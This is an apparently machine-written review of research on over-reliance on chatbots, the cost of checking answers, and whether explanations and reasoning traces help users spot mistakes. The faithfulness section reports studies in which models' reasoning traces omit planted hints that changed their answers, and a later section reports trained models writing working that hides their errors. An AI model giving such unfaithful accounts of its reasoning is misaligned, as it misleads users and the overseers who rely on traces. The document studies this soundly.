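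Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several replacements. Researchers could measure how much of a chatbot's draft remains in the user's final text, or track how its early suggestions affect later turns. They could plant errors in controlled studies and see whether people check. For advice, they could ask people days or weeks later whether they achieved what they wanted, and count it as over-reliance if people relied on the chatbot and did not.

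Planted errors seem the most dependable of these measures, since the researcher knows the truth and can observe what people do, but they work only for claims that are plainly true or false. Counting how many of the chatbot's words survive in the final text cannot distinguish someone who pastes a draft unread from someone who reads it carefully and approves. Measuring outcomes brings back the problem of luck that Guo and colleagues identified, because the supervisor would count as having over-relied if he resigned on sound advice and his new employer then went bankrupt.

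Ibrahim and colleagues want developers and researchers to treat over-reliance as a central problem. They used three language models to judge which of 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025 involved over-reliance. The number of such incidents grew along with the use of AI, and their share of all incidents did not fall. They concede that there is little evidence on chatbots in particular, which they say is partly because suitable measures are lacking. The lack of evidence is a good reason to develop better measures, but it does not show that the problem is large.

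### When checking pays

Checking takes time, so it would be unreasonable to check everything. If a check always finds a mistake when there is one, checking is worthwhile when

probability of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Suppose checking a chatbot's answer takes 5 minutes and an undetected mistake wastes 100 minutes. The user should then check answers only if the chatbot is wrong more than 5% of the time. If it is wrong one time in ten, a user who skips the check loses 10 minutes on average, which is more than the check takes. If it is wrong one time in fifty, the average loss is only 2 minutes, so the user should skip the check.

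Over 1,000 answers, the user of the older chatbot spends 5,000 minutes checking and catches every mistake (not counting the time spent correcting them). The user of the better chatbot doesn't check, misses 20 mistakes and loses 2,000 minutes to them. This user is clearly better off, yet acts on more wrong answers. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a related result with a more realistic model, in which longer checks find more mistakes. As the AI improves, a worker who correctly weighs the time spent checking against the harm from missed mistakes checks for less time, but the share of finished tasks that still contain a mistake stays the same until the AI is so accurate that the worker stops checking.

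Whether an answer is worth checking depends on the stakes as much as the error rate. The supervisor could lose two months' pay, or about 20,000 minutes of work, so a five-minute call to the benefits office would be worthwhile even if the chatbot were wrong only once in a thousand answers. People seem to respond to such considerations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance fell when a correct answer earned more money and when the AI's output was easier to verify. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice and not just an unavoidable bias, though solving mazes for small sums is very different from making a decision about a job.

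However, users rarely know a chatbot's error rate, and learning it takes a lot of checking. By the standard statistical formula that Lijo uses, someone would need to check 59 answers in a row without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. The answers would also have to be on the same kind of question, since accuracy on recipes doesn't show how accurate the chatbot is on benefit law.

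### Why the remaining mistakes are harder to catch

Real checks miss some mistakes. If the five-minute check in the example finds only half of all mistakes, it saves no more time than it takes with the older chatbot, and clearly wastes time with the better one.

Higher accuracy probably also makes checks less effective. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites vigilance research in which people detect a signal less reliably as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that very accurate output can cost more to verify than less accurate output. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who find that supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. Much of this evidence comes from people whose job is to watch or inspect, and a chatbot user has even less reason to stay alert. Ibrahim and colleagues add that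 the mistakes of more capable systems tend to look more convincing.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, found that 11% of the people who described their habits said they checked when something looked suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they knew. This strategy works for obvious blunders but not for convincing mistakes, such as an invented court case with a plausible name.

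People may miss a chatbot's mistakes even when they check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. Those who missed it were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others saw that evidence and misread it. The study is small and covers only programming, but it suggests that counting how often people check overestimates how well they are protected.

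An occasional check can still be more useful than the rule implies. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that as mistakes become rare, checking becomes useful mainly for keeping the user's trust accurate. Someone who never checks will not find out that a chatbot has got worse, or that it is weak on a new subject.

### Is checking a sign of distrust?

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) tested whether people who trust a chatbot more check it less, and found practically no relationship between the two. It surveyed 153 people recruited from technology-oriented online communities. About 70% were students, more than half were aged 18 to 24, and two-thirds used a chatbot every day. They rated statements from 1 to 5, including "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". Of the respondents, 37% agreed with the statement about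 trust and 67% agreed with the one about checking. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people can follow even when they trust a chatbot. The participants' comments fit this, and so does the rule about the effort of checking. People have more reason to check a chatbot they use for work than one they use for fun, even if they trust the work one more. Pyae also found that participants rated their satisfaction with their chatbots much higher (4.22 out of 5) than their sense of control over them (3.33), so checking and correcting answers does not necessarily make people feel in charge.

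However, the zero correlation depends on including five participants who gave the same answer to all ten rated statements, which suggests that they were not reading them. Without those five, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is compatible with no relationship, but also with a weak version of the traditional view. The study used only one question per concept, and such crude measures tend to hide real relationships. The participants also reported their own checking, which people may exaggerate because it sounds responsible.

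Kelley and colleagues' survey gives some reason to keep the traditional view. It covered a representative sample of 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they did it at least sometimes. Many said they checked because they did not trust the output. Some of those who did not check said it was because they trusted the output, and one wrote, "I trust it because it has access to the entire internet". Others said that checking would defeat the purpose of saving time. These are again self-reports, but they indicate that trust reduces checking for some people.

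How much people say they rely on an AI is moderately linked to how they behave in experiments. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more were also more likely to follow its advice. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI less. Lee and See had already written that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. They cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught more of its failures than the others did in one condition (53.4% against 18.7%).

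### The cost of relying too little

Ignoring good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice. If a chatbot correctly tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and they don't call because they think it is probably making things up, the harm may be worse than that caused by any invented court case. Such cases are also harder to count, because people rarely report an AI incident when the AI was right.

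Seeing an algorithm make a single mistake can lead people to stop using it. In 2015, the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm err often abandoned it, even when it did better than the human alternative. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

Trusting an AI too little probably does less harm than trusting it too much, provided the only result is more checking. In Lijo's model, when finding an existing mistake takes five minutes on average, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including the effect of missed mistakes. One who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7 minutes to needless checks. Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not on people, and the 7 minutes do not include what is lost when someone gives up on the tool or rejects correct advice.

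Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. Half saw the advice without an explanation. When people in this group first answered wrongly and the advice was correct, they switched only 30% of the time, which the researchers describe as severe under-reliance. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept it 72% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

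People kept their first answer about 70% of the time when it was wrong and 72% of the time when it was right, which suggests that they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Their reluctance to switch was not unreasonable, though, because the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them, and people on their own were right on 55.5%.

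## What do ordinary users need explained?

If people can hardly tell a chatbot's good advice from its bad advice, an obvious remedy is to tell them more about the chatbot, but it is hard to choose what to tell them. A reply depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and a full account of them would be useless to someone deciding whether to leave a job. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, at first concentrated on what they could extract from a model. Others then started from the questions that users ask.

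### What designers heard from users

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a "question bank" of the questions that each existing explanation method could answer. It has nine categories: what data the system learned from, what its output means, how well it performs, how it works overall, why it gave this result, why it didn't give another, what would happen if something changed, what would have to change to get a particular other result, and which changes would make no difference.

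They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM, whose products mostly helped professionals analyse data or make decisions. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the bank covered 124 of them. Twenty-two of the other 46 had little to do with AI as such. The rest included questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means, and how things turned out for other users.

The designers often ranked "why" questions highest, especially after an unexpected result. One worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted to know the reason for a delay because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about a storm, but they might fix a smaller problem with a phone call. The designers repeatedly ranked performance figures last because users without a technical background could do little with them. This evidence comes from a single company, and it is second-hand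 because the researchers spoke to designers rather than users. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a design method based on users' questions, which guide both the choice of explanation and its evaluation.

Chatbots are harder to explain than such tools. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) point out that a language model can do so many things that even its developers cannot list them all. It may answer the same question differently on a second try, its behaviour can change with an update, and companies keep many details secret. Liao and Vaughan want explanations to be at least reasonably faithful to how the model works, understandable to the person, and useful for what the person is trying to do. Someone who wants a poem for fun, for example, needs hardly any explanation.

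### What chatbot users ask for

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Participants read about a low-stakes request for information and picked the three features they would find most useful. All three groups most often picked sources, an explanation and an indication of confidence, and 72% of end users picked sources. When end users then read about a health question, the share who wanted to know what the system should and should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. This rise is large and makes sense, though some of it may be due to question order, since the health question always came second.

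Only 28% of the end users said current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders. 29% had used or heard of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's abilities and risks. Some of the missing information may exist where end users don't look. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of end users said their tool offered privacy information, and Smith and colleagues suggest that builders know better where to find it.

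Asking people to rate features is less informative than making them choose, because they tend to rate everything as important. Average ratings in this survey ranged from 3.97 to 4.75 out of 5. People may also ask for information they can't use. End users reported a greater shortage of confidence indicators than the other groups, but the IBM designers had found that users struggled to see what a confidence score meant for them. The question *Do sources and statements of uncertainty help users?* is therefore separate from whether users want them.

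Users appear to prefer seeing references to seeing how a model "thinks". *Watching AI Think* (2026) cites a comparison in which references after the answer satisfied users more than step-by-step reasoning or no explanation did. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), older adults judged an AI assistant's explanations by its conversational personality as well as the information it cited. No combination of the two was best for both routine reminders and emergency alerts.

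### Six needs in one answer

These studies suggest that an ordinary user may need to know six things. Suppose the warehouse supervisor lives in Germany and asks a chatbot whether he can claim unemployment benefit if he resigns. People there who resign without good cause normally have to wait twelve weeks for it. A good reply could meet each need as follows.

| What he needs to know | What the chatbot could tell him |
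|---|---|
| What the system can and cannot do | It can explain the general rule, but it can't see his contract, and the employment agency will decide his claim. |
| Why it gave this answer | He plans to resign, and nothing he has typed so far clearly counts as good cause. |
| Where the claim comes from | The agency's page on waiting periods, with a link to the passage. |
| How sure it is | The general rule is well established, but it is uncertain whether his manager's behaviour counts as good cause. |
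| What it knows or assumes about him | It used his stored complaints about the manager. It assumed that he has paid contributions for long enough and has no new job. |
| What would change the answer | Redundancy, documented bullying or a doctor's advice to leave could remove the wait. |

He won't need all six every time, and a chatbot that included them with every recipe would be tiresome. For this question, the last two rows may help him most, because he knows whether he has seen a doctor and the chatbot doesn't have that information.

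### Why so few people complain about explanations

Users rarely bring up explanations on their own. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. A language model extracted the problems people described and sorted them into seven categories from an American government framework for AI risk. Explainability made up 1.23% of these problems, or roughly 400 of about 32,300. Reliability, which includes factual errors, averaged 61.3% across the chatbots.

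Most people may not much care how a chatbot reaches its answers. Li and colleagues found that users wanted explanations mainly when the stakes were high and they had to verify something. Otherwise, some saw explanations as clutter. One wrote, "Probably an average user wants summaries, not the entire thinking logic." Another preferred not to know what was behind the chatbot at all.

But people may also have these needs without using the word "explanation". Someone who complains that a chatbot invented a court case needed to know where the claim came from, but the complaint would probably count as a reliability problem. The framework also has a separate category for accountability and transparency, which averaged 16.1% and may include some of the same needs. And people who complain online usually complain about the answer itself, and are less likely to notice that a warning was missing.

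The 1.23% figure is also imprecise. The model's categories matched the researchers' own labels for 87% of 200 entries, but a random sample of that size would contain only two or three explainability complaints, too few to show how well the model identifies them. The category is still clearly small. Together with the survey, this suggests that few people want a chatbot's inner workings explained, while many want to know whether they can act on its answer.

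### Showing people what a chatbot has inferred about them

Users are often the best people to check what a chatbot assumes about them, which makes this need unusual among the six. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied 20 people who had chatted with Day, the companion chatbot from the study of conversational control. In a two-hour interview, each person saw a map of the topics and values that an AI had inferred from their messages, with the evidence for each. They also judged the AI's attempts to answer questions as they would, and read its reasons.

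In one case, someone asked a user about a recent election, and the AI had to answer as that user. It concluded that the user hadn't voted, partly because the user had complained of being bored at work on election day. If the AI gives its reasons along with its guess, the user can see how weak the evidence is and correct the guess.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers also compared the AI's predictions with participants' answers to a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values. The two agreed moderately well, but the AI overestimated how much people valued independence of thought and action and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Some participants liked seeing themselves from the outside, while others objected that the AI read too much into a passing remark or failed to account for their culture.

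The fact that 13 people were convinced is weak evidence that the AI was right about them. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same vague personality sketch, and on average they rated it as very accurate. Yun and colleagues are also uneasy about their result, and warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot misleads people by appearing to understand them. Showing users the values a chatbot has inferred lets them correct mistakes, but it can also make them feel understood by a system that doesn't serve their interests.

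### What supports an answer and what produced it

A faithful explanation reflects what actually led the model to give its answer. A chatbot's supporting explanation can instead cite reasons that may be true but did not produce the answer. For example, an employer may turn down an applicant because the job has already gone to a friend, and then cite the applicant's lack of experience. The applicant may really lack experience, and that might even have been enough to reject them, but it wasn't why the employer did so.

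*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether the explanation makes sense to people) and utility (whether it helps them do what they are trying to do). An explanation can be clear and persuasive without being faithful. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) adds truthfulness (whether the explanation gets the facts right). A truthful explanation can still be unfaithful, like the employer's remark about experience. If an explanation accurately reports that the model relied on a false belief, it is faithful but not truthful.

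A chatbot's explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer, because it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. Liao and Vaughan reprint an example from an early version of GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Researchers had it translate "The doctor is here" into Portuguese, and it used the masculine noun. When they asked why, it replied that the masculine is usually the default and listed some professions whose default is feminine, including teacher. In a new session, it translated "The teacher is here" with the masculine noun, and again explained that the masculine is the default. If its list had described how it selected nouns, the second translation would have been feminine. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a user would have to compare them to notice the inconsistency.

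### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

The most common test works by planting a cause that the researchers know about. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning trace mentions it:

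**Faithfulness score** = switches to the hinted answer where the trace mentions using the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If the model switches to the hinted answer on 50 questions and its trace mentions the hint on 15 of them, the score is 30%. Careful researchers also allow for switches that would have happened by chance, without the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models then chose (A) more often and wrote plausible arguments for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models had no training in extended reasoning, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

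Researchers at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on two models that did have such training. When the models used the hint, it appeared on average in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek R1's. These rates were higher than those of earlier models without reasoning training, but most traces still omitted a hint that had changed the answer. Unfaithful traces also tended to be longer than faithful ones.

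These scores may understate how informative traces are, because a model can follow a simple hint without any written reasoning. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR used hints that were hard to exploit without working through several steps, and found that the traces almost always showed their use. Traces may therefore record long calculations fairly well but small influences poorly. This is unfortunate for ordinary users, because the influences they would want to know about, such as a loaded phrase in their question, are usually small.

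Developers have since replaced both models in Anthropic's test, so neither percentage should be applied to today's chatbots. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers reasoning models that anyone can download, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers differences between what such models write in the trace and in the final answer. Both cite research on how much the measured rate depends on the software that judges each trace. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for checking whether measures of faithfulness are reliable. In *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues consider it unclear whether the reasoning that users see is faithful. Users should therefore not treat a trace as a complete record of what influenced an answer, even if newer models score better.

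Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so perfect faithfulness isn't a sensible goal. Liao and Vaughan favour asking how faithful an explanation has to be for a given purpose. A developer looking for a fault needs a more faithful explanation than a user with a low-stakes question.

### Parts that a user can change

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that people understand a system when it gives them stable parts they can inspect and change with predictable effects. They call this embodied explainability because the understanding comes from what people do with a system rather than from a description of its insides. They argue that researchers look for explanations in the wrong place.

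Their main example is an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first it uses a simple score:

**Score** = 1 if the heart tracing (ECG) is abnormal + 1 if troponin is raised + 0.5 if the patient is over 65 − 1 if there is a clear cause outside the heart

Patients who score 2 points or more see the specialist. A nurse enters an abnormal tracing for a patient over 65 who is still waiting for a test result for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The score is 1.5. When the result comes back raised, she changes that one entry and the score rises to 2.5. If a doctor asks why the patient now qualifies, she can say that the raised troponin added one point, and the doctor can check the sum.

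The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends the specialist and gives sensible reasons. The doctor asks what it would recommend if only the troponin result changed to normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, but that it would probably still recommend the specialist. The doctor has more text, but still can't predict what the chatbot will recommend when a particular fact changes.

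Pafla and colleagues made up this conversation to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often chatbots behave like this. An experienced cardiologist might also answer that it depends on the overall picture, and people wouldn't usually conclude that the cardiologist can't explain the decision. A clear rule can also be a bad one. Under the clinic's score, a 50-year-old with raised troponin and a normal tracing gets 1 point and no same-day appointment, although raised troponin with chest pain can mean a heart attack. In the argument's favour, anyone who reads the rule can spot that flaw and propose a different weight, whereas people might notice a similar flaw in a chatbot only after many patients.

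The researchers limit their claim to open-ended chat. They accept that a large model could meet their standard if the product around it included parts users can edit, such as a simulator or a visible list of the facts in use.

### When good evidence is enough

For many questions, users need good evidence for an answer and can ignore how the model arrived at it. If the employment agency's page confirms the twelve-week wait, the supervisor has what he needs, even if the model reached the answer in an absurd way. Liao and Vaughan agree that truthful justifications can be useful, whether or not they describe the model's internal process. One of the IBM designers had worked on a tool for doctors and found that they wanted "more discussions about the output, rather than how you get there".

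This works less well when no outside source can settle the question, such as whether the supervisor should resign. The chatbot might list five true reasons to leave when it could have listed five true reasons to stay, and he wouldn't discover this by checking each reason. He would need to know why the chatbot favored leaving, and he can't reliably learn that from the list.

He can test the advice by asking again without the stored complaints, or by describing the same facts as a friend's situation, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. He should try each version several times, because the reply may vary anyway. If the chatbot keeps recommending resignation with the complaints and stops without them, he has learned that they led to the advice. They may deserve that influence, since two years of complaints are evidence about a job, but he can now decide that for himself. Few people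 will do this with today's chatbots. It would be much easier if each reply came with a list of the stored notes behind it and a switch to turn each one off.

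## Do explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, even when no one asks. If the reasons help people judge an answer, people who read them should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If people accept more of both, the reasons have made the chatbot more persuasive without making its mistakes easier to spot. To find out which happens, researchers have to show people some wrong answers.

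### An experiment with 308 people

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults and an invented chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions from a set of 12, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Every question had two possible answers, and Theta gave the wrong one half the time, which participants did not know. Each person saw right and wrong answers with no support, with an explanation, with three links to sources, and with both an explanation and links. To create the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was not. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

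| Theta's answer | No support | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by nearly 5. The second increase is small enough that it could be due to chance, but explanations showed no sign of helping people reject wrong answers. People also rated Theta's justifications almost identically when it was right (5.52 out of 7) and when it was wrong (5.51). Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, they wrote one 65% of the time if it gave no support, compared with 28% if it gave an explanation.

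Sources were the only addition that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. This may be because careful people are more likely to click. Most of those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer, even though the links were real and mostly led to accurate pages.

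Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, though people still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so some of the difference may come from those three questions.

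The differences between the columns are more informative than the high rates of agreement with wrong answers, because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers wanted people to need Theta's help, so they kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Guessing would get half of them right, so the wrong answer tended to look more plausible on these questions. That is probably why, when Theta gave no support for its answers, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

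Theta was also far less accurate than a present-day chatbot would be on most factual questions. If the same rates of agreement applied to a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people would answer about 75% of questions correctly with an explanation and 65% without. Explanations can therefore improve people's answers overall by making them follow an accurate chatbot more often, even if they get no better at noticing when it is wrong.

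Asking the chatbot for more explanation may not help much either. Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT, then had them try the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose more often than it fell.

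### Problems that are too hard to check

Some people in such experiments can work out the answer themselves, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of an explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

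There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a short summary of it, a supporting explanation that another model had written afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers' main measure was:

**False trust** = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
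|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

By Palod and colleagues' own figures, the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust, although the researchers conclude that traces and supporting explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. People who read a supporting explanation accepted slightly more wrong answers than the answer-only group but many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted. People who read the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as the answer-only group. The researchers suggest in a footnote that the answer-only group knew too little to judge a bare answer, which is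 plausible but implies that the explanations helped the other groups somewhat.

Both experiments fit the narrower conclusion that supporting explanations mainly make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Even for this, the second experiment provides little data. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 58.0% is about four judgements.

Participants sometimes reported knowing the answer to a problem immediately. On the problems they said they could not solve, where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 51.2% with a supporting explanation and 58.9% with the trace.

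### Arguments for and against

The group that read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only format that helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summary of the trace also did both, by a smaller margin. People who read both sides accepted about seven fewer wrong answers in every hundred, a difference that could easily be chance with groups of this size.

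The arguments against an answer sometimes had little substance. Those against a correct solution to a calculus problem mostly listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, without pointing to any in the solution. A reader who can't do the calculus can't tell whether such a warning applies. But people who read these arguments also accepted more right answers than the answer-only group did, which wouldn't happen if the arguments just made people doubt everything.

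People respond to arguments against an answer as well as to arguments for it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), 3,000 ratings of answers to common-sense questions shifted when people read arguments for the answer, against it or both. The study also found that a language model's arguments could lead people to less plausible conclusions. A two-sided explanation can therefore mislead users if its arguments for the wrong answer are more persuasive.

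Participants in these studies judged correctness or plausibility, so the results do not show whether two-sided explanations improve personal decisions. A two-sided explanation would at least give the warehouse supervisor the case for staying as well as for resigning.

### What people make of a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace comes from the process that led to the answer, even if it leaves out some of what influenced the model. Yet participants in Palod and colleagues' study found it the least helpful way to understand how the AI had reached its answer. They called the trace helpful for this 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the supporting explanation, which a different model had written without seeing the trace. Users' feeling that they understand how an AI reached its answer therefore seems to be poor evidence that they do.

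Whether people found a trace helpful also affected how they judged the answers. When they found it helpful, they judged 87% of the answers correct, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged only 36% of the answers correct, and 67% of their judgements were right. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may be a useful warning, though an unreliable one because traces can be confusing for other reasons. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long traces were repetitive, and several lost track when the model went back to correct itself.

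The "thinking" that a chatbot displays may contain no reasoning about the problem. In *Watching AI Think*, people described a bad habit or a difficult feeling to a chatbot, and some saw a sentence about the chatbot's aims before its advice. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every case. People who saw a sentence about offering emotional support found the chatbot warm and empathic. Those who saw one about relying on expertise found it competent and trustworthy, even though calling advice "evidence-based" provides no evidence. Those who saw no thinking felt that the chatbot had made little effort.

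### Flawed reasoning in a confident tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice mistakes in an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers planted mistakes in some of the reasoning. Each of 800 participants read one example and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69.0% of the examples with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the examples that had none.

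Missing steps are probably hard to notice because readers see nothing to object to and may fill the gap themselves. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common kind of mistake in reasoning from six models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models checked the planted examples, they were also worse at detecting omissions than other mistakes, so a second chatbot may miss the same gaps as the reader.

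The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, adding phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt" to some examples and "might" or "perhaps" to others. People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident examples, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hesitant ones. Their trust in the system hardly differed between the three tones.

These averages appear to include the examples without mistakes, in which any reported error is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have led people to report fewer false alarms as well as fewer real mistakes, and the two can't be separated using these averages. Moral judgements are also an unusual test, because readers often have their own opinions. People who agreed more with the verdict tended to report fewer errors in the reasoning, perhaps because they saw no need to examine an argument for something they already believed. Finding a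 mistake in the argument could also have turned people against the verdict.

### Why weak explanations persuade

Kim and colleagues suggest that readers who lack time or knowledge judge an explanation by surface features such as fluency and detail. A chatbot's wrong answers can be as fluent and detailed as its right ones. Psychologists had already found that people often accept explanations with little or irrelevant content.

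*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people who read longer explanations were more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. The explanations came from models that are now well out of date, including GPT-3.5, but newer models would not necessarily change how readers respond to length.

In two studies, explanations did little or nothing to improve people's accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people were given GPT-4o's predictions and decided whether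 a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned above a certain amount. Explanations made them follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and did not improve their accuracy.

Preference training may make the problem worse, because annotators who like fluent, detailed answers reward them even when the answers are wrong. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared small language models before and after this training. They looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that other AI models, acting as readers, had accepted without seeing the working. For one of the small models, seeing the working led the readers to reject 72% of these answers before preference training and 60% afterwards. More capable models also tended to write working that made their mistakes harder to detect. In a separate check, the AI readers agreed only moderately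 with human readers, so the size of the effect on people is uncertain.

### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* argued that explanations do help when they make an answer easier to check than to find. Suppose a chatbot claims that 8,633 is not a prime number. Testing this from scratch is tedious, but if the chatbot explains that 8,633 equals 89 × 97, users can check the claim with one multiplication. Most of Theta's explanations, by contrast, offered further facts that people were no more able to check than the answer, since the researchers had asked them not to search the web.

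The best evidence for this view comes from a study that used a recent model. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave students ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose six questions that GPT-5 answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly.

| | GPT-5's answer only | With GPT-5's explanation |
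|---|---|---|
| Accepted GPT-5's answer when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when GPT-5 was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Correct answers overall | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Here explanations helped whether GPT-5's answer was right or wrong, and people who read them did better than GPT-5 alone, which scored 60%. A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the text. Each group had only 20 people, all science or engineering students. They still left more than half of GPT-5's mistakes uncorrected.

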